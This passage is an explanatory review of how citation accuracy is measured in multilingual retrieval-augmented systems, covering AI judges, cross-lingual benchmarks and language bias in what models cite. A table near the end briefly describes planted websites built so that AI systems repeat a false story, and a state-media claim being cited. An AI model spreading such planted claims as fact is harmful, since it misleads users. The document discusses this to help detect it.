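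An AI judge is a general language model that receives the sentence, the passage and written instructions, and returns a label. It can distinguish full from partial support and follow special rules, such as rejecting a page about the wrong person. For the 2024 TREC track, Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human assessors on answers from 45 systems. On 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages that the assessors judged from scratch, the labels matched 56% of the time. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 18% of the pairs, compared with 35% for the assessors.

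On another 4,165 pairs, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and the match rate rose to 72%. Seeing the label may have helped them notice evidence, or they may simply have accepted the label.

GPT-4o nevertheless ranked the systems in much the same order as the assessors did. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other, was above 0.79. Errors that affect two systems about equally cancel out, so an AI judge with many wrong labels can still be good enough to choose between them, but not to assure a reader that a particular citation is sound.

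Some researchers combine the two methods to get cleaner data. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025), a study of which languages models prefer to cite, kept a cited sentence only if both a majority of its AI judges and an entailment model accepted it. This filter left 792 sentences.

### When the claim and the source are in different languages

If Fanar answers in Arabic from an English page, the program has to compare texts in two languages. It can translate the passage into Arabic, translate the answer into English, or use a model that handles both languages directly.

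In *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering*, Muller, Wieting and colleagues (2023) tested these options on XOR-AttriQA, their collection of about 10,000 labelled examples in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. The answers came from CORA, a system that searches Wikipedia in many languages and writes a short answer in the language of the question. Three people judged each example. In one round, they worked in the language of the question, with passages in other languages translated into it. In another, different people judged English translations.

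The researchers expected that when CORA gave exactly the reference answer, at least one of the passages it retrieved would nearly always support it. In Japanese, 47% of these answers had no support in any retrieved passage.

| Language | Exactly correct answers that a retrieved passage supported | Accuracy of simple word matching | Accuracy of an entailment model on English translations | Accuracy of PaLM 2 after training on 250 examples |
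| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bengali | 67.3% | 87.1% | 91.8% | 92.3% |
| Finnish | 80.4% | 85.6% | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| Japanese | 53.1% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 96.4% |
| Russian | 67.5% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 94.5% |
| Telugu | 93.1% | 88.6% | 94.2% | 94.8% |

Some of the unsupported answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. In others, the passage helped but was not enough to support the answer. For example, when asked for the mother tongue of the Marma people, CORA correctly answered "Burmese" from a passage about the Burmese language that never mentions the Marma. CORA used a small model by today's standards, so current systems may do better.

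The accuracy columns overstate how well the methods work. In Japanese, the top-ranked passage supported only 11.8% of the answers, so a program that rejected all of these passages would be right 88% of the time. Word matching, which accepts a passage if it contains the answer, barely beats that. The entailment model and PaLM 2 do improve on that baseline. The 250 training examples are few enough for most regional teams to label.

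Translation caused fewer problems than Muller and colleagues had feared. The two groups of annotators disagreed on 4% to 11% of the examples, but a manual review found no disagreements caused by translation errors. In one example, the question was how many countries there are in the United States, and the answer was "50". The source passage said that the United States is "composed of 50 states, a federal district" and several territories. English speakers accepted the passage as support for the answer, but Telugu speakers rejected it, probably because they took the word "countries" more literally. The ordinary reader's judgment, on which the definition relies, can therefore differ between language groups.

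AI judges are also weaker in languages with less training data. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) describes a judge that breaks its verdict into many smaller questions, such as whether a claim follows from the evidence without further inference. The judge scored at least 80 in French and Spanish, about 75 in Arabic and Thai, 68 in Burmese and 65 in Amharic.

A regional model can make a better judge than a general one. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained 8B models to grade answers from 1 to 5 and measured the correlation between their grades and reference grades, where 1 is perfect. After training on English examples only, a general model reached 0.84 in English but 0.59 in Basque. Latxa, a Llama model adapted for Basque, reached 0.86 and 0.77 with the same training. Adding examples in Spanish and Basque raised the general model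 to 0.76 in Basque and Latxa to 0.81. These grades are for overall quality, so the gain may differ for citations, but a team with a model like SEA-LION has good reason to try it as a judge.

### MIRAGE-Bench and MEMERAG

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Thakur, Kazi and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest of these tests, with 11,195 questions in 18 languages, including Arabic, Indonesian, Thai, Swahili and Yoruba. The questions and passages come from MIRACL, the search test in which native speakers marked the relevant Wikipedia passages. Every model gets the same passages, some relevant and some not, so the test measures how a model writes and cites but not how well it searches.

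The researchers scored 19 models on seven features. One is support, where a multilingual entailment model estimates how well the cited passages support each sentence. Another is citation quality, which measures whether the model cites the passages that people marked as relevant. The rest cover the answer's language, its fluency, its overlap with a GPT-4 answer, and related measures. Small models had basic problems in 2024. Gemma 1.1 2B often answered in English, and the Qwen 2 and Gemma models cited too few passages.

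For the overall ranking, GPT-4o compared pairs of answers to 100 questions per language. Comparing all 19 models on one question took 171 comparisons and cost $5 to $10. To avoid that cost on the remaining questions, the team trained a small statistical model to predict GPT-4o's ranking from the seven features. The average τ between its rankings and GPT-4o's was 0.909.

That figure calls for caution because the small model was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts on 17 of the 19 models, and when the team held out four models, its predictions were poor in Japanese and Russian. In the seven languages where the team tried dropping the support and language features, agreement with GPT-4o never fell and mostly rose slightly. GPT-4o apparently chose the winners for their content and fluency, so a high rank on MIRAGE-Bench is weak evidence that a model's sources support its answers. Nobody checked GPT-4o's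 choices against human labels either. The separate support scores are a better guide for choosing a model for its citations.

*MEMERAG* (Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues, 2025) is a test for AI judges. The researchers took 250 MIRACL questions each in English, German, Spanish, French and Hindi and had five language models answer them. Native speakers then labelled all 2,322 sentences in the answers, using a flow chart to choose one of ten detailed labels, such as "contradiction" or "adds new information". A developer can run an AI judge on the same sentences and count how often its labels match the native speakers'. MEMERAG can't test whether a judge detects that a source is out of date, because the researchers removed questions whose answers change over time.

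### Cited reports from four languages of news

The 2025 TREC track RAGTIME is closer to what a regional news assistant does. It replaced NeuCLIR, a track on Chinese, Persian and Russian news (*Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track*, 2025). In *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues report that 13 teams took part. The teams' systems had to search about a million news articles in each of four languages (Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian) and write a report in English that cited the relevant ones. People who could read the language of each cited article judged whether it supported the sentence that cited it.

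Assessors also listed the facts that a good report should contain. No system covered more than about 23% of them with a properly supported sentence, so a report can have decent citations and still omit most of what the reader needed.

An automatic version of the evaluation, with Llama 3 70B as the judge, scored the same reports much more leniently than the human assessors did. For the system that the assessors rated best on support, it counted 93% of the sentences as supported, compared with the assessors' 64%. The two rankings agreed only moderately, with a τ of 0.66 for support.

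An error in assigning the work left 7,961 of the 25,032 citations without a human label, so the organisers used GPT-5 Mini to label them. It was so strict that the systems' final scores closely followed those they would have had if every missing label were "not supported". AI judges therefore don't all err in the same direction, and a team can't correct for leniency without measuring it for its own judge and instructions. The human labels aren't certain either. When the organisers spot-checked them, they agreed with the assessors only roughly four times in five, about as often as GPT-5 Mini did.

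Lawrie and colleagues conclude that citation accuracy is "quickly becoming a solved" problem for systems that check their output. The scores from human assessors don't support that yet, although the strict rule for sentences with several citations lowers those scores. The organisers also replaced Arabic with Spanish for 2026, which is a further drawback for teams working on Arabic.

### 150 questions about African companies

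These tests all supply their own documents. In November 2026, *Attribute or Abstain* (Gibba, Mandara and Mohamed, 2026) tested systems on the live web, where small companies have few pages, many of them out of date. Its test, AfriBizClaims, has 25 questions for each of six countries. The questions are in English for Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, in French for Senegal and in Portuguese for Mozambique. None are in an African language such as Swahili or Yoruba, so the results don't show how well the systems or the judge would handle one.

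Of the 150 questions, 84 ask for a list, such as three cold-chain logistics companies in Kenya. The other 66 name a company and ask, for example, whether it is operating and where its head office is. For 24 of these 66, the researchers invented the company, so the only right response is to leave every field empty. A system must give one source for each value it reports.

Three systems used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

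- The web system sent the question to Google and gave the model the top five pages.
- The BM25 system searched a fixed collection by matching words and gave the model the top five passages.
- Konexium, an agent pipeline from a product that hadn't launched yet, planned its own searches, visited company websites and ran several checks before it reported a fact.

An AI judge from OpenAI compared each claim with the cited page. It labelled the claim as supported, partly supported, unsupported or about the wrong company, or marked the page as unreachable. Unreachable pages don't count towards precision.

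| Measure | BM25 | Web | Konexium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision, averaged over queries | 98% | 98% | 68% |
| Precision, over all claims | 98% | 98% | 39% |
| Coverage: answerable fields about named companies with a supported value | 63% | 78% | 0% |
| Unanswerable fields left empty | 100% | 99% | 89% |
| Empty fields that really were unanswerable | 73% | 85% | 52% |
| Invented companies for which it reported real firms | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
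| Model cost for all 150 questions | about $0.05 | $0.09 | about $0.93 |

Konexium never gave a correct answer about a named company. On 45 of the 66 questions it did no research, because it had no function for checking a single company. On the other 21 it ran a general search, and in 20 of those cases it reported firms other than the one named. When asked about the invented company "Benue Crestline Agro Industries Ltd", it listed 17 real ones. Most of the substitutes were consultancies or company-registration services, so it probably treated "Is this company registered?" as a request for firms that register companies.

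The table therefore overstates Konexium's restraint. Konexium left 89% of the unanswerable fields empty, mainly because it hadn't started on the question. Where it did search, it left 55% empty. It researched only five of the invented companies, and those were the five it failed on, because it answered each time instead of declining.

The simple systems' 98% score is partly a result of how they are built. They give the model five pages or passages and tell it to copy a value only if one of them contains it, and to cite that page. The judge then checks whether the cited page contains the value. A model that follows these instructions will almost always pass, even if it finds very little. For Mozambique, every judged BM25 claim had full support, yet the system found only 26% of the companies needed to answer the list questions, compared with 70% for the English questions. BM25 had a further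 advantage because it searched a collection of pages that the other two systems had found.

The simple systems made mistakes typical of local business data. For example, the model gave a factory's location as the head office and confused Dana Pharmaceuticals with Dana Drugs Limited on a directory page.

Gibba founded Konexium, which is a conflict of interest, although the result hardly favours the product. The test covers one agent pipeline and one language model, so it isn't evidence against agents in general. On list questions, Konexium found as many suitable companies as the web system did. The test does show that checking evidence is of little use if the system has not retained which company the user named.

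### Per claim or per query

Konexium's precision was 68% by one count and 39% by the other. Suppose a system answers ten questions. Nine answers contain two claims each, all supported. The tenth contains 22 claims about the wrong companies, none of them supported.

precision per claim = 18 / (18 + 22) = 0.45

precision per query = (9 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 0.90

The per-claim figure is the share of all claims that have support, and one long bad answer can dominate it. The per-query figure gives every answer the same weight, so it describes a typical question better but doesn't show how much false material a bad answer contained.

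Konexium's precision was 84% on the 84 list questions and zero on the 20 questions where it reported other firms. Its average over these 104 queries is 84 × 0.84 / 104, or 68%. The named-company questions on which it reported nothing are apparently left out of the average, which is another reason to publish coverage next to precision. Gibba and colleagues chose the per-query figure as their headline after seeing the labels, but they report both.

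### A failed human check

All these figures depend on the AI judge. To check it, two of the paper's authors, working together, labelled 102 claims without seeing the judge's labels or the names of the systems. They agreed with the judge on 76 claims, or 75%, which sounds respectable. But most of the claims had support, so two people who labelled at random in the right proportions would also have agreed often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

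κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The annotators labelled 97 of the 102 claims as supported, or 95.1%. The paper's precision figures imply that the judge did so for about 81, or 79.4%. The chance that both choose "supported" independently is

pₑ ≈ 0.951 × 0.794 ≈ 0.755

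or about 0.76, since the other labels add almost nothing. With an observed agreement of 76/102, or 0.745,

κ ≈ (0.745 − 0.755) / (1 − 0.755) ≈ −0.04

The agreement was slightly worse than chance. An annotator who marked every claim as supported without reading it would have agreed with the judge 79% of the time, more often than these two did.

Most of the disagreement came from one rule. In 18 of the 26 cases, the claim was about a company other than the one in the question. The annotators accepted these claims because the page described that other company, although the written guide said to reject them. On this sample, Konexium's precision is 97% if support depends only on the page and 50% if the claim must also concern the right company. Applying the guide's rule to the human labels raises kappa to 0.78, but that replaces the annotators' judgement with the rule under test. The annotators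 also got two of five control questions wrong, accepting a page that no longer existed. The researchers report the check as a failure and don't treat the 0.78 as validation.

A second AI judge, from Anthropic, labelled the same claims and agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.94. This shows that the instructions are clear enough for two models to apply them in the same way, but the labels could still be wrong. Both models learned from similar text and received the same instructions and copies of the pages, so they could make the same mistakes. For example, both might misread a Portuguese legal term in the same way, and only someone who knows the language and the subject could discover the error. Both judges got all five control questions right, but five is too few to establish that their labels are correct.

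Kappa can also make a good check look bad. When nearly all labels are the same, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. Cruz Blandón and colleagues therefore also report Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement depends less on this imbalance. For support labels in Hindi, their annotators' agreement was 0.89 on AC1 and 0.70 on kappa. Publishing the full table of which labels each side chose is best, because it shows readers where the disagreement lies.

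Human labels can be unreliable even with trained assessors. In the 2024 TREC study, an independent person relabelled 537 pairs for an analysis of disagreements. That person's agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.27 with GPT-4o and 0.07 with the original assessor. Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that AI judges can replace people, but 0.27 is also low, and one extra judge working in English can't settle the question for other languages.

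*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used AI judges in multilingual settings. Eight of them, including MIRAGE-Bench, didn't compare the judge's verdicts with human or reference labels, and some others did so only in English, where problems are least likely. The review also cites an experiment in which AI judges had an average kappa of about 0.3 across 25 languages, and their verdicts were least consistent in languages with little training data.

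### A test set for one region

A team building a regional system could test its citations as follows:

1. Collect questions from people who live in the region, in the dialects and mixtures of languages they use. Include some about changing facts, some about people or companies with similar names, and some with no answer in the collection.
2. Save every cited passage with its date, because web pages change. Also record the full answer, so that annotators can tell what "he" or "the ministry" refers to.
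3. Write the rules before anyone labels anything. They should cover partial support, simple arithmetic, translated passages and sources about the wrong person or place. Try them on about 30 answers, and rewrite any rule that annotators understand differently.
4. Have at least two native speakers label the same claims separately, with control questions mixed in. MEMERAG's English annotations took about 25 hours for 250 questions, so this is affordable for most teams.
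5. Make sure that the sample has plenty of unsupported claims, for example by including answers from weaker models. If 95% of the claims have support, the test can hardly show whether a judge notices the rest.
6. Compare the AI judge with the human labels in each language separately. Report the share of unsupported claims that it catches as well as agreement and kappa. With 100 claims and 90% agreement, the margin of error is about six points either way, and it is wider if many claims cite the same page.
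7. Publish precision per claim and per query, together with recall, coverage, and separate scores for whether the answers are correct and current.
8. Repeat the human check whenever the judge, its instructions or the language model changes, with some questions that the developers haven't used to improve the system.

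## When the sources are in several languages

A regional system often has pages on the same subject in two languages. For example, a ministry may publish its visa rules in Arabic and English, and Wikipedia may have an article in each language. The two versions rarely match exactly. The Arabic page may include local details that the English one leaves out, while the English page may be longer or more recent.

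Searching in both languages usually helps. Chirkova, Rau and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-augmented generation in multilingual settings*, gave Command-R, a 35-billion-parameter model from Cohere, Wikipedia passages and asked it questions in 13 languages. They scored the answers by character 3-gram recall, the share of overlapping three-letter strings from the words of the correct answer that appear in the output. An answer that spells "Sofya Kovalevskaya" as "Sofia Kovalevskaia" scores 69%, whereas it would score zero under exact matching.

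| Arabic questions from | No search | English Wikipedia | Arabic Wikipedia | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MKQA, translated from English | 26.4 | 45.9 | 36.3 | 49.0 |
| XOR-TyDi QA, asked by speakers of each language | 47.7 | 52.9 | 65.5 | 66.6 |

Searching both editions gave the best score on each test, but which edition did better alone depended on where the questions came from. Tests translated from English therefore make English pages look more useful than they would be to people in the region.

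When pages are available in two languages, the retriever can rank one language higher, and the model can take its answer from one language or cite it more often. Researchers call this language preference, and it can be useful. *MLAIRE* (2026) notes that people prefer results in their own language. It also reports that replacing an English passage with an equivalent one in the question's language made answers more accurate and more often in the right language. The preference does harm when the system favors a worse page because of its language.

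### Preference in the search

Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2024), in *Faux Polyglot*, tested retrievers on 170 documents about an invented festival and an invented war, spread evenly over English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic. On average, 68% of the top ten results were in the language of the question, compared with the 20% expected from an even mix.

Park and Lee (2025), in *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*, looked for a preference for English as well. They translated retrieved passages into one language at a time, ranked them again and measured how far they rose:

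score = 100 × Σ max(old rank − new rank, 0) / Σ (old rank − 1)

The sums cover the translated passages. If one passage rises from fifth to second and another stays third, they gain 3 places out of a possible 4 + 2, so the score is 100 × 3 / (4 + 2), or 50. Passages that fall count as zero, so even a random reshuffle of 50 passages would score about 34. With BGE-M3, translation into the question's language scored 39 to 56, and translation into English scored about 43 to 47. Translation into other languages scored 33 to 39, close to chance.

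Park later revised the finding about English with Kim and other colleagues in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026). They found that English Wikipedia had the page with the answer in 73% of cases and Arabic Wikipedia in 0.6%, so a retriever with no language preference would still return mostly English pages. They used a regression to predict each score from facts such as how often a language holds the answer, and treated the remainder as the true preference. They conclude that, after this adjustment, the preference for English largely disappears and retrievers favour the question's language.

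Their corrected scores are less clear-cut. The question's language ranked first for English, Chinese, Japanese and Portuguese questions, but English still ranked first for French, Italian and Spanish questions, and Japanese was narrowly ahead for Korean ones. English also has the most pages and the most answers, so a regression over eight languages can hardly separate a preference for English from the larger supply of English material. The same problem affects *All Languages Matter* (2026), in which English and the question's language together made up around 60% of the candidates with a BGE reranker. The preference for the question's language is better established, because Sharma's collection had equal numbers of documents in each language.

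### Which page the answer comes from

Sharma and colleagues also gave language models two partly contradictory documents in different languages. For example, one might describe a planet full of minions and the other a planet full of wonders. The models took the answer from the document in the question's language 42% of the time and from the other document 30% of the time. Only 9% of answers used both, and the rest matched neither.

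The gap was widest for broad questions, at 57% to 25%. It almost vanished, at 41% to 40%, for questions about a fact that only one document contained. The models could evidently read the foreign document, but a user had to know what to ask for. An Arabic speaker who asks a general question may never learn that an English page gives a different account.

When neither document was in the question's language, the models used English documents 49% of the time and Arabic ones 40%. All these figures are for models from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus.

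### Answers in the wrong language

English passages can also change the language of the answer. When Chirkova and colleagues gave Command-R short instructions in English and no passages, it answered 94% of Korean questions in Korean. With passages from English Wikipedia, the share fell to 54%. Better instructions fixed most of this:

| Instructions, with English passages | Korean | French | Russian |
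| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In English, without naming a language | 54.3% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| In English, naming the user's language | 96.8% | 89.6% | 80.6% |
| In the user's language, without naming it | 98.3% | 96.8% | 94.7% |
| In the user's language, naming it | 100% | 98.6% | 96.5% |

The weaker SOLAR model, trained mainly on English, reached only 69% in Korean with the instructions in the bottom row. When the researchers also told it to write names in Korean script, the figure fell to 53%.

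An answer in the right language can still contain English names. In a manual check of 50 Command-R answers per language, five correct Russian answers and six correct Chinese ones had names in English, but no French answers did. Another six Russian answers spelled a name differently from the reference. These faults make it harder to find the name in a local source, though they may seem small to a reader.

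### Citing one document in nine languages

*Linguistic Nepotism*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, isolates the choice of which document to cite. It starts with 270 English questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, with an average of about 3.5 relevant web documents per question. OpenAI's o3 wrote a short report on each question from the English documents, citing one document per sentence. After checks that the cited documents supported the sentences, 792 sentences remained.

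The researchers gave six open models a question, its documents and one of these sentences, followed by an opening bracket. The next token should be the number of the right document. They then used Google Translate to put that document into another language, left everything else in English and ran the test again. For a language ℓ,

accuracy(ℓ) = sentences for which the most probable next token is the right number / 792

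drop(ℓ) = accuracy(English) − accuracy(ℓ)

| Model | English | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili | Drop, English to Bengali | Drop, English to Swahili |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4% | 59.5% | 56.6% | 53.0% | 10.8 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 62.6% | 47.6% | 41.3% | 30.4% | 21.3 | 32.2 |
| Aya 23 8B | 60.0% | 43.2% | 27.2% | 22.4% | 32.8 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 83.0% | 72.6% | 65.4% | 54.7% | 17.6 | 28.3 |
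| Gemma 3 27B | 86.2% | 78.4% | 77.9% | 74.0% | 8.3 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.9% | 67.3% | 68.8% | 67.3% | 17.1 | 18.6 |

Every model did best with the English document. The average drop from English was eight or nine points for French and Spanish, while the drop for Swahili ranged from 12 to 38 points. Model size doesn't explain the Swahili range, since the 70B Llama model lost more than the 8B one. Official support for a language doesn't explain it either. Aya doesn't officially support Bengali or Swahili, but Qwen 3 8B supports both and still lost 32 points in Swahili.

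Gemma 3 27B, the base model for Fanar-27B, had the smallest drops in Arabic, Bengali and Swahili, while Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest in the other five languages. The Arabic result is mildly encouraging for Fanar, although the study didn't test any model adapted for a single region.

Differences in script can't be the main cause of the drop, because the average drop was largest for Swahili, which uses the Latin alphabet. They may still contribute, since Van Dort and Heuss found signs that models cite partly by matching names, and a name in Bengali script no longer matches its English form.

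For all six models, the loss from translation was greatest when the cited document was in the middle of the input. In Llama 3.1 8B, the choice of document emerged around layers 20 to 22 of 32, and later layers rarely changed a wrong choice.

Most people would ask a regional model questions in their own language, so the test with translated questions is more relevant to them. For this test, o3 wrote new reports in each language from the translated documents. In 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the cited document was in the question's language and the others were in English. With Arabic questions, Gemma was right 85.9% of the time in this case and 80.8% when it had to cite an English document among Arabic ones. Llama 70B showed almost no difference, at 83.7% and 84.3%. Models are therefore less likely to fail to cite Arabic pages when answering an Arabic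 speaker than the results for English questions suggest.

### Irrelevant documents in English

A language preference matters most if it makes a model cite the wrong page. To test whether it does, the researchers took 231 English questions from MIRACL, each with one relevant passage and one irrelevant passage on a similar topic. When they translated the relevant passage and left the irrelevant one in English, accuracy fell in 41 of 48 combinations. One question asked for the length of the Omo River in Ethiopia. The Korean passage gave it as 760 kilometres, but the model cited an English passage about the river's tributaries.

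Giving the models relevant passages in a language other than English had mostly small and uneven effects. Gemma's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 88.7% for both Arabic and Swahili. Aya's fell from 73.6% to 56.7% for Swahili but rose slightly for Arabic. Llama 8B did better with passages in Korean, Russian or Swahili than in English, which contradicts the paper's statement that accuracy consistently dropped. The test had only 231 questions, so a change of one percentage point is two or three answers.

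With questions in other languages, the error tended to be the opposite. Accuracy was generally lowest when the relevant passage was in English and the irrelevant one was in the question's language, especially for Bengali and Swahili. A regional system may therefore cite a local page that covers the topic but lacks the answer, when an English page contains it.

### How much of the drop is preference

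The drops in citation accuracy could have other causes. Google Translate may have garbled some documents, and o3 wrote the sentences from the English originals, so the sentences share words with those documents. *Linguistic Nepotism* includes several controls. In the most informative one, all the documents are translated, so there is no English one to prefer.

| Model | Swahili drop, other documents in English | Swahili drop, all documents in Swahili | Difference |
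| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.4 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 32.2 | 23.4 | 8.8 |
| Aya 23 8B | 37.6 | 31.1 | 6.5 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 28.3 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.6 | 9.6 | 9.0 |

The remaining drop probably occurs because the models have trouble matching an English sentence to a Swahili document. The paper takes it as evidence that the English preference persists, but a model can't favour an English document that isn't there. If so, competition from English documents accounts for only five to nine points. It accounts for more in some other cases, such as about 21 points of Aya's 33-point drop for Bengali. A reader misses the Swahili page either way, but a ranking rule that favours Swahili won't help if the model can't read Swahili well.

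The researchers also used a program that estimates translation quality to check whether worse translations led to more citation errors. The correlations were close to zero, between −0.08 and 0.04. However, their test with a second translation system, Tower-Instruct 7B, shows that translation matters a great deal. Gemma's drop for Arabic grew from 7.8 to 59.8 points, and the estimated quality of the Arabic documents was much lower. Its drop for Russian grew from 9.1 to 16.1 points even though the estimated quality was slightly higher, so the program apparently doesn't measure everything that affects citation.

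Another control used MIRACL questions and passages originally written in the eight languages, with English as the translation. Every model cited the original more accurately than its English version. For Arabic, Gemma scored 82.3% with the original and 64.2% with the translation. The preference for the question's language therefore isn't limited to machine-translated questions. But the passages cited more accurately were again the originals, and o3 had again written the sentences from them.

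Only one control puts English at a disadvantage, by using English texts that are themselves translations. Llama 3.3 70B wrote English reports from Chinese, Persian and Russian news. When every article was translated into English, citations fully supported 34% of the sentences. That share was only 13% when the Persian articles stayed in Persian, 23% when the Russian articles stayed in Russian, and 28% when the Chinese articles stayed in Chinese. Damage from translation therefore can't fully explain why English does better. However, the test scores complete reports, so it can't separate how well the model cites from how well it reads.

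None of the citation tests separates the effect of a document's language from the effect of the sentence being based on that document. A better test would use pairs of pages that people wrote independently in two languages, and sentences stating facts found in both pages. Until someone runs such a test, the size of the preference is uncertain, and the 38-point figure is best read as an upper limit for one model and one language.

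### Translating, balancing and training

All the remedies in this table were tested on MKQA and scored by character 3-gram recall. The tests used different models, so the gains are only roughly comparable.

| Change | Model and questions | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions in the user's language that name it | Command-R, Russian | 32.5 | 53.2 |
| Translating all passages into the question's language | Aya Expanse 8B, Korean | 40.6 | 49.7 |
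| Translating all passages into the question's language | Aya Expanse 8B, Chinese | 32.6 | 38.3 |
| Searching Arabic and English Wikipedia, not just English | Command-R, Arabic | 45.9 | 49.0 |
| Language-coupled training | Qwen3-8B, average over languages | 34.8 | 63.2 |

Changing the instructions is the easiest remedy and should come first. Some of the measured improvement comes only from scoring, because the reference answers are in Russian and a correct answer in English gets little credit.

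Translating the passages helps if they end up in the question's language. When Park and Lee translated everything into English for Korean questions, the score fell to 38.1. The main drawbacks of translation are the delay and the risk of errors. For SEA-LION v4.8, passages translated into Khmer would also take up a lot of the model's input. Park and Lee raised the Korean score to 55.0 by adding versions of the passages that a model had rewritten using its own knowledge. This method is a poor choice for a system that cites sources, because the rewritten text can contain claims that the original page doesn't support.

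Developers can also balance the languages in the search, for example by searching each language separately and reserving places for the best results from each. *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Task* (2025) notes that translating only the question into English limits the search to English documents. Adding more languages brings diminishing returns. When Chirkova and colleagues went from two Wikipedia editions to all 13, the MKQA score rose from 65.0 to 66.2 in French but fell from 61.0 to 59.4 in Russian. For most regional systems, the local language and English are probably enough. If a language has no relevant passage, its reserved place should stay empty, since a model may cite whatever fills it.

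In *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained models to search in several steps. The first search covers documents in the question's language, the second covers all the other languages, and any further search covers only English. The model can answer at any point.

In each training step, the model answers the same question in several languages. The program compares each answer's reward with the group average and makes the behaviour behind the better answers more likely, so a strategy that works in French can also improve Arabic. The reward is character 3-gram recall, minus a penalty if several wrong answers resemble each other, which is meant to stop training from settling on one shared mistake.

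With Qwen3-8B, language-coupled training raised the share of answers in the right language to 99.4%, from 74.2% with ordinary RAG. Part of the large gain in recall comes from teaching the model to search at all. A similar training method without the coupling reached a recall of 50.8, and the language-coupled version scored 12.4 points higher. The researchers also used recall as the training reward, which favours their method on that measure. On a measure that looks for the whole answer, the gain was smaller, from 40.6 to 47.6.

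Qi and colleagues report that their method also did best in languages left out of training, which included Thai and Bengali. But they scored answers, not citations, so a team would still have to test whether the model cites the right page. The fixed search order is also risky for recent facts. If the model finds an outdated Arabic page in the first search and answers from it, it never receives the newer English one.

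## When the retrieved passages are wrong

A search can return a passage that is recent, on the right subject and in the user's language, but still leads the model to a false answer. Outdated pages can also mislead the model, as can the kinds of passage in this table. The examples are invented and concern Jordan's health minister.

| Kind of passage | Example | What would expose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
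| False | A news site reports that the minister has resigned, which isn't so | An outlet that did its own reporting |
| About someone else | A page describes the career of a surgeon with the same name | A birth date, home town or employer that doesn't match |
| Mistranslated | "The ministry denied a shortage" has become "the ministry announced a shortage" | The page in its original language |
| Machine-written | A program wrote the minister's biography and made up a university | The biography's own sources, if it has any |
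| Planted | Twenty new websites carry the same bribery story so that AI systems will pick it up | Who runs the sites, and whether anyone else has the story |

These kinds overlap, since people who plant pages often have a program write them. A machine-written page can also be correct. Separating the kinds still helps, because a check that catches one may miss another. For example, comparing birth dates won't catch a false report about the right person.

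Unlike most wrong passages, one about the wrong person may be entirely true. This kind of mistake caused 4.5% of the chatbots' errors in the February 2026 news test, and it also occurred in the test on African companies. The share is probably higher for local questions, because pages about little-known people give fewer details to tell them apart. Arabic names make this harder, since one name can have several spellings in Latin letters. A retriever has to accept near matches to find pages that use other spellings, but it will then mix up people with similar names.

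### A false answer with a good citation

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), contains an example of a false answer with a source. GDI asked two language models whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. It hadn't, but Russian state media had reported that it had. In one run, Mistral Large answered yes and named the Russian defence ministry as its source.

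That answer passes the "according to" test for attribution because the ministry did make the claim. A system could therefore reach a citation precision of 100% even if every claim it repeated were false.

Claude Sonnet 5 instead attributed the claim to the ministry, and added that all the reports it had found came from Russian state media and that it couldn't find independent confirmation. This answer is both supported and true, because it asserts only that the ministry made the claim.

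### When a passage contradicts what the model knows

A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between retrieved passages, or between a passage and the model's parametric knowledge, which is stored in its weights. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) groups methods for handling the second kind into those that make the model follow the passage and those that make it rely on its parametric knowledge. Neither approach can always be right. The model should follow a passage that reports the appointment of a new minister, but it should rely on its parametric knowledge if a passage gives the wrong date for a well-known war.

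*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, November 2026) tested how models make this choice. It used 3,629 English questions about news events, such as whom Joe Biden nominated to lead the US health department in December 2020. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote three news-style passages of similar length: one with the right answer, one with a plausible false answer and one with neither. Lai and Huang first asked each model the question without a passage to find out what it knew, then added a passage and varied the instructions.

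The basic instructions let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge, and told it to give the answer it judged correct when the two conflicted. The Verify version told it to check whether the passage was reliable, then either answer from it or abstain. The table gives the share of answers that repeated the false claim.

| Model | Older events, basic | Older events, Verify | Newer events, basic | Newer events, Verify |
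| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 93.4% | 89.0% |
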